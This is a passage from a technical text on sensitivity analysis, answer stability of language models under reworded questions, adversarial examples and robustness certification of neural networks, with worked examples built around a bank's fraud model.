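The simplest design starts from a typical record, moves one variable to a low and then a high value, and returns it to its original value before moving the next. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) gives three reasons for its appeal. If only one variable moved, it must have caused any change in the output. Modellers also trust the starting record and prefer to stay near it, and models crash less often when fewer variables move.

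Varying one variable at a time is adequate for a linear model because each variable has the same effect whatever the values of the others. This is not guaranteed for neural networks and tree ensembles, and the method tests very few of their possible inputs. If each variable's range is one side of a cube and the typical record is at the centre, every tested point lies within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube. That sphere fills about half of the cube in three dimensions but only 0.25 percent in ten. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and found that about a third relied on one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis.

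An example with two variables shows what the design can miss. Suppose the fraud model looks at whether a payment comes from a new device (x₁) and whether it goes abroad (x₂), each coded as 0 or 1, and computes:

score = 0.1 + 0.8 · x₁ · x₂

| New device | Payment abroad | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.1 |
| Yes | No | 0.1 |
| No | Yes | 0.1 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 |

The analyst starts from an ordinary domestic payment on a known device and changes each of the two variables separately. The score stays at 0.1 both times, so the analyst would conclude that neither variable matters, although changing both together raises the score to 0.9.

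### Sobol indices

Computing Sobol indices avoids this problem by varying all the inputs together and dividing the output's variance among them. Hall and Gill ask a different question. Saltelli and colleagues call a study of how much the output varies "uncertainty analysis" and reserve "sensitivity analysis" for finding which inputs are responsible, though many fields use the second term for both.

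Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues (2022), in *Variance-based sensitivity analysis*, give two indices for each input X<sub>j</sub> of a model with output Y:

S<sub>j</sub> = V(E(Y | X<sub>j</sub>)) / V(Y)

T<sub>j</sub> = E(V(Y | X<sub>~j</sub>)) / V(Y)

Here E is an average, V is a variance, and X<sub>~j</sub> stands for all the inputs except X<sub>j</sub>. The first-order index S<sub>j</sub> is the share of the variance that fixing X<sub>j</sub> would remove, on average. The total-effect index T<sub>j</sub> is the share that would remain, on average, if all the other inputs were fixed, so it includes every interaction that involves X<sub>j</sub>.

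Suppose that in the fraud example each variable is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other. The four scores have a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 0.12. The average score is 0.1 on a known device and 0.5 on a new one. The variance of these two averages is 0.04, so S₁ = 0.04/0.12 = 1/3. For T₁, the device doesn't affect the score for domestic payments, but for payments abroad it moves the score between 0.1 and 0.9, a variance of 0.16. The average of 0 and 0.16 is 0.08, so T₁ = 0.08/0.12 = 2/3. The indices for x₂ are the same. The difference between T₁ and S₁ is the interaction's share of the variance, 1/3.

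Real models have too many possible inputs for an exact calculation, so analysts estimate the indices from samples. For T<sub>j</sub>, they draw N random records a<sub>i</sub>, make a copy a<sub>i</sub><sup>(j)</sup> of each with a fresh value for variable j, and compute:

T<sub>j</sub> ≈ (1/2N) Σ<sub>i</sub> [f(a<sub>i</sub>) − f(a<sub>i</sub><sup>(j)</sup>)]² / V(Y)

Each term changes only one variable, but from a different random starting point, so some of the changes to x₁ in the example will start from a payment abroad. With k inputs, the calculation takes N(k + 1) runs of the model. It shows that an input interacts with others, but Lo Piano and colleagues note that it doesn't show which ones.

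### A network for diagnosing diabetes

*Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, by Jiaxuan Miao and Sergey Matveev, applies Sobol indices to a network small enough for the method to work well. The network takes eight facts about a patient, passes them through a single layer of ten neurons and outputs the probability of diabetes. Miao and Matveev trained it on 500 patients, and it was right for 82.5 percent of another 200.

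The estimates of the sensitivity indices gradually settled as the sample size grew from 128 to 65,536 points. Glucose, body mass index and age had the largest first-order effects on the output. Blood pressure and insulin strongly influenced the layer of ten neurons, but their influence weakened before the output. An analyst who looked only at highly activated neurons could therefore overestimate how much blood pressure affects the diagnosis.

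To check the ranking, Miao and Matveev retrained the same kind of network on half of the inputs at a time. Average test accuracy was about 80 percent with glucose, body mass index, age and insulin, and about 69 percent with number of pregnancies, blood pressure, skin thickness and hereditary risk. On 200 patients, this is a difference of about 22 correct diagnoses, so the ranking seems to have separated more useful inputs from less useful ones. The drop from 82.5 to 80 percent is only five patients, which could easily be chance.

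The retraining supports the claim that four inputs carry most of the information in the data that the network can use. It doesn't show that the original network uses those inputs correctly, because Sobol indices, like RF-GAP weights, would describe a model trained on shuffled labels just as accurately.

Miao and Matveev found the method impractical for VGG-16, an image network, because images have many more inputs. Each 32-by-32-pixel image had three colour values per pixel, for a total of 3,072 inputs. With N at 65,536, the formula N(k + 1) gives about 590,000 runs for the diabetes network and about 201 million for the image network. Drawing every pixel independently would also produce random noise, and the network's response to noise may be largely unrelated to its response to photographs.

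They instead changed one pixel of a real picture at a time and measured the change in each block of the network:

s = ‖B(x + ε)‖ − ‖B(x)‖

B(x) is the vector of numbers that the block outputs for picture x, ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector, and ε changes only one pixel. The first block's sensitivity differed between red, green and blue, while deeper blocks responded similarly to all three. Miao and Matveev accept that they can't draw many firm conclusions from these maps. The formula also compares only the lengths of the outputs, so if a block's output changes from (3, 4) to (4, 3), the measured sensitivity is zero because both lengths are 5.

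### Correlated variables and impossible records

Lo Piano and colleagues state that variance can be validly divided into separate shares when the inputs are independent. Inputs in real records seldom are. Suppose that in the bank's data, payments abroad always come from new devices and domestic payments never do. Fixing either variable then fixes the score, so both first-order indices equal 1 and the shares add up to 2. Both total-effect indices are 0, because once one variable is fixed, the other is fixed too and cannot change the score. The model's formula has not changed, but the indices no longer divide the variance between the two inputs.

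An analyst can ignore the correlation and sample each variable independently, but many of the resulting records will be unrealistic. The diabetes data include a 32-year-old who has had eight pregnancies and a 21-year-old who has had one. Independent sampling could combine them into a 21-year-old with eight pregnancies. The network was trained on few or no such patients, but its outputs for them count as much towards the indices as its outputs for realistic patients.

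Some patients also have a recorded insulin level of 0, presumably because nobody measured it. Part of insulin's influence could then come from whether a doctor ordered the test, and the index can't separate this from the effect of the insulin level itself.

Small perturbations of real records reduce the problem, since a record that changes by 1 percent usually remains plausible. Analysts can also change related variables together, for example by replacing a patient's age and number of pregnancies with those of another real patient. Saltelli and colleagues consider it desirable for a method to be able to treat a group of inputs as a single input. The groups must still be roughly independent of one another for the shares to add up.

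### How much a clean random test proves

For a test of stability, the analyst can add random noise to every variable at once and count failures, meaning changes larger than the tolerance. If the true failure rate is p, the probability that n independent samples all pass is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately:

p ≈ 3/n

If 3,000 samples produce no failures, the analyst can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. This bound doesn't depend on the kind of model or the number of variables, so it is useful for models too complicated to analyze directly. But for a bank that handles ten million payments a month, it still allows up to 10,000 failures a month.

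The bound holds only for the distribution that produced the samples. If the analyst added noise of up to 50 cents, the bound doesn't apply to changes of 5 dollars. It also doesn't cover perturbations found by a deliberate search, which can find cases that random draws almost never hit. If an unstable interval in a tree ensemble covers one ten-thousandth of the sampled range, 1,000 draws would miss it about nine times in ten.

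The samples must also be independent. Suppose an analyst makes 50 noisy copies of each of 20 customers and finds no failures. With n = 1,000, the bound would be 0.3 percent. But if the model is completely unstable for 5 percent of customers and stable for the rest, a sample of 20 has a 36 percent chance (0.95<sup>20</sup>) of including none of the unstable ones. For a claim about customers in general, n is therefore closer to 20 than to 1,000.

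### Simulated scenarios

In a scenario test, the analyst changes several variables together. To simulate a recession, a lender might reduce every borrower's income by 10 percent, raise the unemployment rate from 4 to 9 percent and recompute the predicted defaults. The tolerance is now a range around the expected result. If the model normally predicts that 3 percent of borrowers will default, experts might decide beforehand that the recession figure should fall between 5 and 9 percent.

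If the figure falls inside the range, the model's prediction is consistent with the experts' estimates, but the experts could be wrong. Records from a past recession are better evidence because they include the true outcomes. A figure outside the range is often easier to interpret. For example, if the lender trained the model only on years of low unemployment, the model could not learn the effect of high unemployment, so its prediction may barely change.

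Hall and Gill also recommend testing values that should never occur, such as negative ages, text in place of numbers, or amounts 10 to 20 percent beyond anything the lender expects. Analysts who can't think of interesting cases can score a large number of random records and look for strange results. These tests are good at exposing software faults. Saltelli and colleagues report that analysts who vary all the inputs together nearly always discover errors in the model.

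### Rewording questions for language models

A language model's input is text, so an analyst can't add 1 percent to it. The nearest equivalent is to reword a question without changing its meaning. The right answer stays the same, so any change in the model's answer is evidence of instability.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on factual questions and mathematics problems. They had a language model write the rewordings and used two automatic checks to remove any that changed the meaning. People reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed that the questions were equivalent in 92 to 98 percent of cases. The researchers also turned off the randomness that language models normally use to choose words.

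Average accuracy usually moved by 5 percentage points or less, but individual answers were much less stable. For up to 23 percent of questions, the grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade across all wordings. The average does not show this because changes in opposite directions cancel. If rewording turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same even though twenty answers changed.

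However, some of these changes don't involve a correct answer. Answers to factual questions were graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted. On one set of factual questions, the older model GPT-3.5 was right 9.1 percent of the time with the original wording and 6.8 percent by majority vote, but its grade changed on 21.8 percent of questions. A correct answer could have been involved on at most 15.9 percent of questions (9.1 + 6.8), so the rest of the changes must have been switches between answering wrongly and declining to answer.

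The same pattern appears in medicine. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports on four systems that answer questions about images of tissue samples. Rewording the questions had no detectable effect on the systems' accuracy, but it changed 8 to 23 percent of their answers. A hospital that checked only accuracy would not notice that two doctors who phrase a question differently could get different diagnoses for the same patient.

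Language models can also give different answers when asked the same question twice, so some disagreement between wordings could be randomness. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compares the two effects. Rewording changed correctness more often than repetition did in 11 of 12 combinations of model and question set. For Qwen-3 8B on one set, the figures were 17.2 percent for rewording and 6.6 percent for repetition.

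The effects are much larger when a model must solve each problem in every wording. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with an average of about 20 rewordings per problem. The model Phi-4 solved 93.4 percent of a set of school mathematics problems in their original wording, 99.2 percent in at least one wording, but only 38.2 percent in all wordings.

The last figure depends heavily on the number of wordings tested. A model with an independent 95 percent chance of success on each of 21 wordings would get all of them right only 34 percent of the time. The result is therefore compatible with a modest error rate on each wording, and a study with five rewordings would have produced a much higher figure.

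Some rewordings may also have changed the problem. In one example, Phi-4 had to add up the thicknesses of four books. When the problem was reworded as a series of questions, Phi-4 replied that there was not enough information. The shortened version that Thakur and colleagues print contains no thicknesses, and if the full version left them out too, the reply was right. They used language models to check the rewordings and grade the answers. When they used different models for these jobs, the average share of problems whose answers went from right to wrong fell from 46 percent to as low as 34 percent. They did not measure how well the models agreed with human judges.

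Some tests find no instability. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) examines which subject language models protect first in an emergency, for example when a dog and a painting are left out in the rain. Across 262 reworded prompts, four models showed no reliable change in how often they put the living subject first. The paper limits its conclusion to the rewordings it tested, and the 3/n bound is restricted in the same way.

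### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

A model can seem unstable because the scoring method fails to recognize a correct answer. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that this explains much of the prompt sensitivity reported in earlier studies. Those studies often searched the response for an answer in a fixed format, or compared the probabilities the model gave each option. If a change in the instructions leads a model to express the same answer differently, these methods may mark it wrong.

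Hua and colleagues gave seven models the same questions with 12 different sets of instructions. Under rigid scoring, the accuracy of one model, Gemma-2, on a set of science questions ranged from 25 to 90 percent, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another language model judged whether each response matched the correct answer, the standard deviation was only 0.5 points. The models' ranking also became much more consistent.

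This is strong evidence that rigid scoring can exaggerate swings in accuracy, but individual answers are still unstable. Hua and colleagues also had people grade responses to 300 questions. For 73 percent of them, the grade was the same under all 12 sets of instructions. They cite this as a sign of stability, but correctness changed at least once for the other 27 percent, even with human graders. Their experiment varied the instructions and answer format, while Faghih and Thakur reworded the questions themselves. Thakur and colleagues also used a language model as the judge, so rigid matching can't explain their results.

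### Humanity's First Exam

Most of these studies used older or smaller models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on tasks that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The 544 prompts form 136 families, each with an original prompt and three close variants. Every model answered every prompt six times.

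The main score estimates the probability that a model would answer all four prompts correctly four times each, which makes 16 correct answers in a row. If c of the six answers to a prompt are correct, the probability that four answers drawn at random from the six are all correct is:

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from c. A prompt with six correct answers scores 15/15 = 1, and one with a single mistake scores 5/15, or one third. The family's score is the product of the scores for its four prompts.

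The best five models answered 96 to 98 percent of prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent on the family score. Family scoring also widened the gaps between models. GPT-6.2 Astra led Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 on the family score. About 4 points of the 29.4-point gap came from Opus declining to answer.

Some drop is unavoidable when one mistake in 16 counts as failure. If mistakes were independent and equally likely on every prompt, a model that was right 97 percent of the time would get 16 in a row only about 60 percent of the time. The actual figure was 86 percent, so mistakes cluster on particular prompts. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from consistent mistakes, on prompts that a model got wrong all six times.

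The clusters are also narrow. Among the best 12 models, 61 to 85 percent of the families with any mistake had them on only one of the four prompts. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, but the other three prompts produced few mistakes, so a tester who tried only those three would have missed the problem.

Scoring errors probably explain little of this. A language model reviewed the answers marked wrong and judged only about 3 percent of them possibly correct. About 73 percent of the wrong answers involved misperceiving an image, and letting the models reason more helped much less with images than with text.

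Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that had caused at least one of their trial models to fail, so the 86 percent is not an estimate of everyday reliability. Unlike the rewordings in the other studies, the variants can change names, layouts or details and may have different correct answers, so a model that fails one variant has not always contradicted itself. People solved the original prompts 91 percent of the time, but each person tried a prompt only once and nobody attempted the variants, so there is no human family score to compare with the models'.

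## Worst-case perturbations of neural networks

The 3/n bound for random perturbations is not enough for a fraud model, because criminals can adjust a payment until it passes. The analyst then needs to know whether *any* small change would alter the decision. For a record x, a decision F(x) and a distance ε, the worst-case question is whether:

F(x + δ) = F(x) for every perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

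The answer depends on how the analyst measures the size of δ. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single input, so for an image, a limit of ε = 8/255 lets every colour value change by up to 8 levels on a scale from 0 to 255. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, which grows with both the number of inputs that change and the size of each change.

### Why random tests miss the worst case

Suppose a linear model has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1, and each input can move up or down by 0.01. Moving one input shifts the score by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. If all the inputs move up together, the shifts add up to 1,000 × 0.001 = 1.0. If each input moves in a random direction, most of the shifts cancel, and the total has a standard deviation of only √1,000 × 0.001, or about 0.03.

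If a shift of 0.5 is enough to change the decision, the chance that a random perturbation produces a shift that large is less than 1 in 10<sup>54</sup>. An analyst who tried a million random perturbations would find no failures and would correctly conclude that random failures are extremely rare. But anyone who knew the signs of the weights could change the decision on the first attempt.

With n equally weighted inputs, the worst shift in the score is √n times the standard deviation of a random shift. This ratio is about 32 for 1,000 inputs and 5.5 for a customer record with thirty fields. Random tests are therefore less misleading for records with few fields than for images. Even with thirty fields, though, all the changes push the score up in only one random draw in a billion.

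### Adversarial examples

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, gave the first account of adversarial examples in deep networks, which were altered images that looked the same as ordinary ones but that the networks misclassified. This was puzzling because the networks did well on new test images. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be so improbable that test sets almost never contain them, yet lie close to virtually every test image. The linear model above is similar, since harmful combinations of changes are extremely rare but exist for every record whose score is near the threshold.

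Early explanations blamed the networks' nonlinearity and overfitting. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the main cause is that networks behave too much like linear models, in which many tiny changes add up. This view led them to a fast attack:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∂L/∂x)

L measures the model's error on x, and each component of x moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises that error. This finds the exact worst case for a linear model, but a single large step may miss it for a deep network because the gradient can change along the way.

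Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If a step takes the input outside the allowed set, the attack moves it back to the nearest point in the set. The procedure resembles activation maximization, except that it raises the model's error instead of a neuron's activation.

A gradient attack can fail even when adversarial examples exist. Suppose a bank rounds its fraud scores to the nearest 0.1. A tiny change to a payment usually leaves the rounded score the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide the attack. A slightly larger change could still move the score across the fraud threshold. Researchers call this problem gradient masking, and it has made many defences look stronger than they were.

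To make testing more reliable, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein combined four attacks into a standard test called AutoAttack. One of the four uses random search instead of gradients. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), they retested more than 50 defended models with it and found that earlier tests had overstated most models' accuracy under attack by more than 10 percentage points.

AutoAttack is also only a search, so a model that withstands it may fail against a better search. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe test problems whose designers deliberately included adversarial examples that PGD struggles to find. On these problems, a tester who relied on PGD could declare a network robust when the designers knew it wasn't.

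### Lipschitz bounds

A robustness certificate is a proof that no perturbation in a stated set changes the decision. One way to obtain it is to limit how fast the network's output can change. A function f has Lipschitz constant K if, for all inputs:

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ K ‖x′ − x‖

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) explain in *LipNeXt* how this leads to a certificate. If the decision depends on the sign of f(x), no perturbation shorter than |f(x)|/K can change it. For the linear model with 1,000 inputs, K is the length of the weight vector, 0.1 × √1,000, or about 3.16. A record with a score of 2 therefore has a certified radius of 2/3.16, or about 0.63. Moving every input by 0.01 is a perturbation of length 0.32, so the certificate covers it.

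The exact constant of a deep network is hard to compute, so analysts usually multiply the constants of its layers. The product is a valid upper bound, but it can be far too high. Consider a small network with one input:

y = ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(1 − x)

The first layer turns x into two numbers and has a Lipschitz constant of √2. The second layer adds them and also has a constant of √2, so the product is 2. But only one of the two neurons can be active at a time, and the network computes the distance between x and 1, so its true constant is 1. The certified radius is therefore half of what it could be. Further layers can multiply the error.

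Hu and colleagues avoid most of this loss by designing the network for certification. They use orthogonal matrices, which change the direction of a vector but not its length. Every layer then has a constant of at most 1, and so does the whole network. However, a bank can't apply this design to a network it has already trained.

### Interval bounds and branching

Another approach follows the whole perturbation set through the network. In interval bound propagation, the analyst starts with the lowest and highest value of each input and computes a range for each neuron, layer by layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the rule for a linear step with weights W and biases b:

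l<sub>y</sub> = W⁺l<sub>x</sub> + W⁻u<sub>x</sub> + b,  u<sub>y</sub> = W⁺u<sub>x</sub> + W⁻l<sub>x</sub> + b

Here l and u are the lower and upper ends of each range, W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. A negative weight turns the highest input into the lowest output, so the rule swaps the ends. ReLU then replaces any negative end with zero. For the small network above, with x between 0.9 and 1.1, the ranges are:

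| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| x − 1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 − x | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 0.1 |
| ReLU(1 − x) | 0 | 0.1 |
| y | 0 | 0.2 |

The true maximum of y is 0.1, half the computed bound. One neuron reaches 0.1 only when x is 1.1 and the other only when x is 0.9, but interval propagation adds the two maxima as if they could occur together. If the decision changes at y = 0.15, the network is safe on this range, but the method can't prove it. Interval propagation never certifies an unsafe range, but a range it fails to certify may be safe or unsafe.

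The bounds usually get looser with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some tighter bounds inside a verifier with interval bounds to save memory. The final bounds changed by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and up to 792 in a six-layer one, which makes them useless for most purposes.

A tighter method called CROWN keeps track of how each neuron depends on the original input. When a ReLU's input z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, a straight line bounds its output from above:

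ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

In the example, this gives ReLU(x − 1) ≤ 0.5(x − 0.9) and ReLU(1 − x) ≤ 0.5(1.1 − x). When the method adds the two lines, x cancels, leaving a bound of exactly 0.1. In larger networks, there is usually some slack between the bound and the true maximum.

Branch and bound can remove the slack by splitting the problem into cases, where even simple intervals give the right answer. If x is at least 1, the second neuron is off and y is at most 0.1. If x is below 1, the first neuron is off and y is again at most 0.1.

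With enough time, this procedure either proves the property or finds a counterexample. But each neuron that could be on or off can double the number of cases, so 300 such neurons can produce about 10<sup>90</sup> cases. The general problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method is fast on all of them. Good verifiers use tight bounds to rule out most cases early and check the remaining ones in parallel, thousands at a time.

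### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing produces a certificate just by running the network many times. The analyst adds random noise to the input, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and takes the class that the network chooses most often. The resulting "smoothed" classifier is a new model, and the certificate applies to it rather than to the original network. Its certified ℓ2 radius is:

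R = σΦ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>lower</sub>)

Here p<sub>lower</sub> is a lower confidence limit on the share of noisy copies that the network assigns to the leading class, and Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts that limit into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

The formula works because moving the input by δ moves the cloud of noisy copies by δ, and the old and new clouds overlap. If the leading class has a share p of the copies before the move, its share afterwards is at least Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). The leading class therefore keeps its majority as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ<sup>−1</sup>(p).

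*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) gives typical settings for small images: a σ of 0.25, 100 noisy copies to choose the leading class, 10,000 more to estimate its share, and a failure probability of 0.001. If p<sub>lower</sub> is 0.9, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. If p<sub>lower</sub> is below 0.5, the classifier gives no answer. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, p<sub>lower</sub> is only 0.9993, so the radius can't exceed about 0.80 with these settings.

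Random sampling can support a worst-case claim here because the noise is part of the model. The method works on networks of any design, since the analyst doesn't need to inspect the layers. However, it takes 10,100 runs for each input, the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, and the noise usually reduces accuracy. The method also suits images better than customer records, because normally distributed noise has no clear meaning for a field such as whether a payment goes abroad.

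### What a certificate covers

A certificate covers only one input, so the bank has to compute a new certificate for each new record. With a network designed for Lipschitz bounds, this takes little more computation than an ordinary run, so the bank could attach a certified radius to every decision. With branch and bound, a single difficult record can take many minutes.

A proof also covers only the perturbations in the stated set. A proof for changes of up to 50 cents in a payment doesn't apply when the customer switches to a new phone or when the customer population changes. Analysts can choose other sets if they can describe them mathematically. In the competition that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues organized, for example, one group of problems covers tiny camera movements in a room, and another covers slanted versions of handwritten digits.

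Finally, a certificate proves that small changes to the input won't change the decision, but not that the decision is correct. If a fraudster's record gets a low score and a certificate, the model is proven to miss the fraud even after small changes to the record. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) reports that its method certified 46.12 percent of CIFAR-10 test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.141, but only 35.95 percent of all test images were both certified and correctly classified. More than a fifth of the certified answers were therefore wrong. Researchers usually report certified accuracy, which excludes these wrong answers.

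The same paper examines how rounding affects certificates. Most certificates are proved for exact arithmetic, but the computers that run the models round their results at every step. When the certificates also had to account for rounding, the share of CIFAR-10 images that were both certified and correctly classified fell from 35.95 to 27.52 percent at best. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the fall was under half a point, so the effect depends heavily on the model.

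### Attacked and certified accuracy

Researchers measure robustness using accuracy under attack and certified accuracy. Accuracy under attack is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly when attacked. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves that no allowed perturbation can cause a misclassification. As *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes, accuracy under attack can't be lower than certified accuracy on the same network. The network's true robust accuracy lies between the two.

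*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects results from RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack. Its newest model dates from 2024. The table compares its best results with recent certified ones. TinyImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Images | Perturbation | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | Attack | Bunzel |
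| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | Certificate | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | Certificate | Ladner and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet | ℓ∞, 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% | Certificate | Ladner and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | Attack | Bunzel |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | Certificate | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | Certificate | Hu and colleagues |
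| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | Certificate | Hu and colleagues |

The first two rows use the same images and perturbations, but the robust accuracies differ by about 40 points. Loose proofs explain little of this difference. The verifier ran out of time on only 1.34 percent of the images for the certified network, so that network's true robust accuracy is at most 36.83 percent. The network in the first row may be much more robust, but nobody has proved it. To make proofs feasible, researchers train networks in a way that greatly lowers ordinary accuracy.

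The verifier's limits matter more with smaller perturbations. At 2/255, the network in the table has a certified accuracy of 66.04 percent, and the verifier timed out on 6.58 percent of the images, so the network's true robust accuracy is between 66.04 and 72.62 percent. For a wider version of the same network, the range is 60.28 to 74.61 percent, so the wider network may be more robust despite its lower certified accuracy.

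The ℓ2 results look better partly because the perturbations are much smaller. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 36/255 is spread evenly, each value changes by 0.65 of a level. Changing every value by 8 levels, as the ℓ∞ tests allow, produces a perturbation about 12 times as long.

Smoothing can reach larger radii on ImageNet. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 32.7 percent at an ℓ2 radius of 1.5. It also reports certificates at a radius of 2 with σ = 0.25. The standard formula would need about 10<sup>16</sup> noisy copies to certify that radius, so not all of the paper's figures can come from that formula. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) finds that methods using diffusion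 models, a type of image generator, still have the highest certified accuracy on ImageNet but take 9 to 12 times as long as its own method.

Training a network to resist attacks also lowers its accuracy, though usually by less than training it for certificates. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary models of the same design and found that the robust ones were on average 7.92 percentage points less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 8.52 points less accurate on ImageNet. A bank that accepted such a loss would make more mistakes on ordinary customers but leave fewer openings for attackers.

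### The 2026 verification competition

The annual competition gives each verifier a network, a set of inputs, a property and a time limit, and the verifier has to prove the property or find a counterexample. In 2026, 13 tools took part. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines CROWN's bounds with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94 percent), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. A deliberately simple tool that ran PGD and then computed bounds without branching solved 46 percent.

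Vibecheck came second with 3,108 problems solved. Its two developers built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI coding tool. In the main track, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues recorded no incorrect results for Vibecheck, one for the winner and 94 for another leading tool. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. A bug in a verifier can cause it to certify an unsafe network, so the organizers eventually want tools to supply proofs that a separate program can check.

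The 94 percent figure doesn't mean that a verifier can certify 94 percent of a typical network's decisions. The organizers and participants chose the problems to compare tools, and many of the networks are small:

| Task | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
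| CIFAR-100 image classification | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier | 138 million | Up to 150,528 |

The number of parameters (weights and biases) in a network is alone a poor guide to how hard verification is. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its 18 problems allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers are tiny because their designers cut them to two or three layers to make verification possible. Modern language models are also based on transformers and can have millions of times as many parameters.

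The collision-avoidance networks are closer in size to a bank's model for tabular data. Each has 300 neurons and advises a pilot which way to turn. When researchers first verified these networks, some problems took days and others never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each problem. Exact verification may therefore be practical for a small fraud network with a few dozen inputs.

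### Certificates for large models

The largest certified network in these results is the ImageNet classifier by Hu and colleagues, with 2 billion parameters. It reached this size because its design makes the Lipschitz bound easy to compute. Memory is a major obstacle for ordinary networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights of a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons take up about 4 gigabytes. Computing CROWN bounds for a network with one such layer took nearly 27 gigabytes. They halved the memory needed on each processor by splitting the work between two, but in deeper networks this required interval bounds, which caused the loss of precision described above.

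Language models are also difficult to check because their inputs are words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>47</sup> possible sequences of ten. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model may have to check every sequence in the worst case. The paper also argues that Lipschitz bounds suit language models badly because they measure distances between the lists of numbers that represent words, not differences between texts. The bounds also become looser with each layer, and enforcing them limits how sharply the model can focus on one word.

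Researchers worked around this for the sentence classifiers in the competition. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The researchers then reword the sentence, draw a box around the resulting lists and verify that a small classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. The proof doesn't cover the language model, so a rewording that the researchers didn't try could produce numbers outside the box.

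Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, verify one layer of a language model at a time, since verifiers can't yet handle a full model. They compare the layer with a sparse autoencoder or a similar network and prove a limit on how far the two can differ when synonyms replace words. They build the sets they verify from activations observed at each layer, so the proofs don't cover the whole path from the sentence to the model's answer.

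Their experiments also test whether maximum activation analysis survives small changes to the input. In one layer of GPT-2, an early language model, replacing one word with a synonym left an overlap of only 27 percent between the two lists of the 20 most active features (shared features divided by all features on either list). After the researchers retrained an autoencoder to follow the model more closely, they could prove that only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features would stay on the list. The autoencoder may not be the only cause of this instability, because a one-word synonym also changed GPT-2's prediction of the next word in 21 percent of cases. Some of those changes could be reasonable, since a different word can justify a different continuation.

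## Worst-case perturbations of tree ensembles

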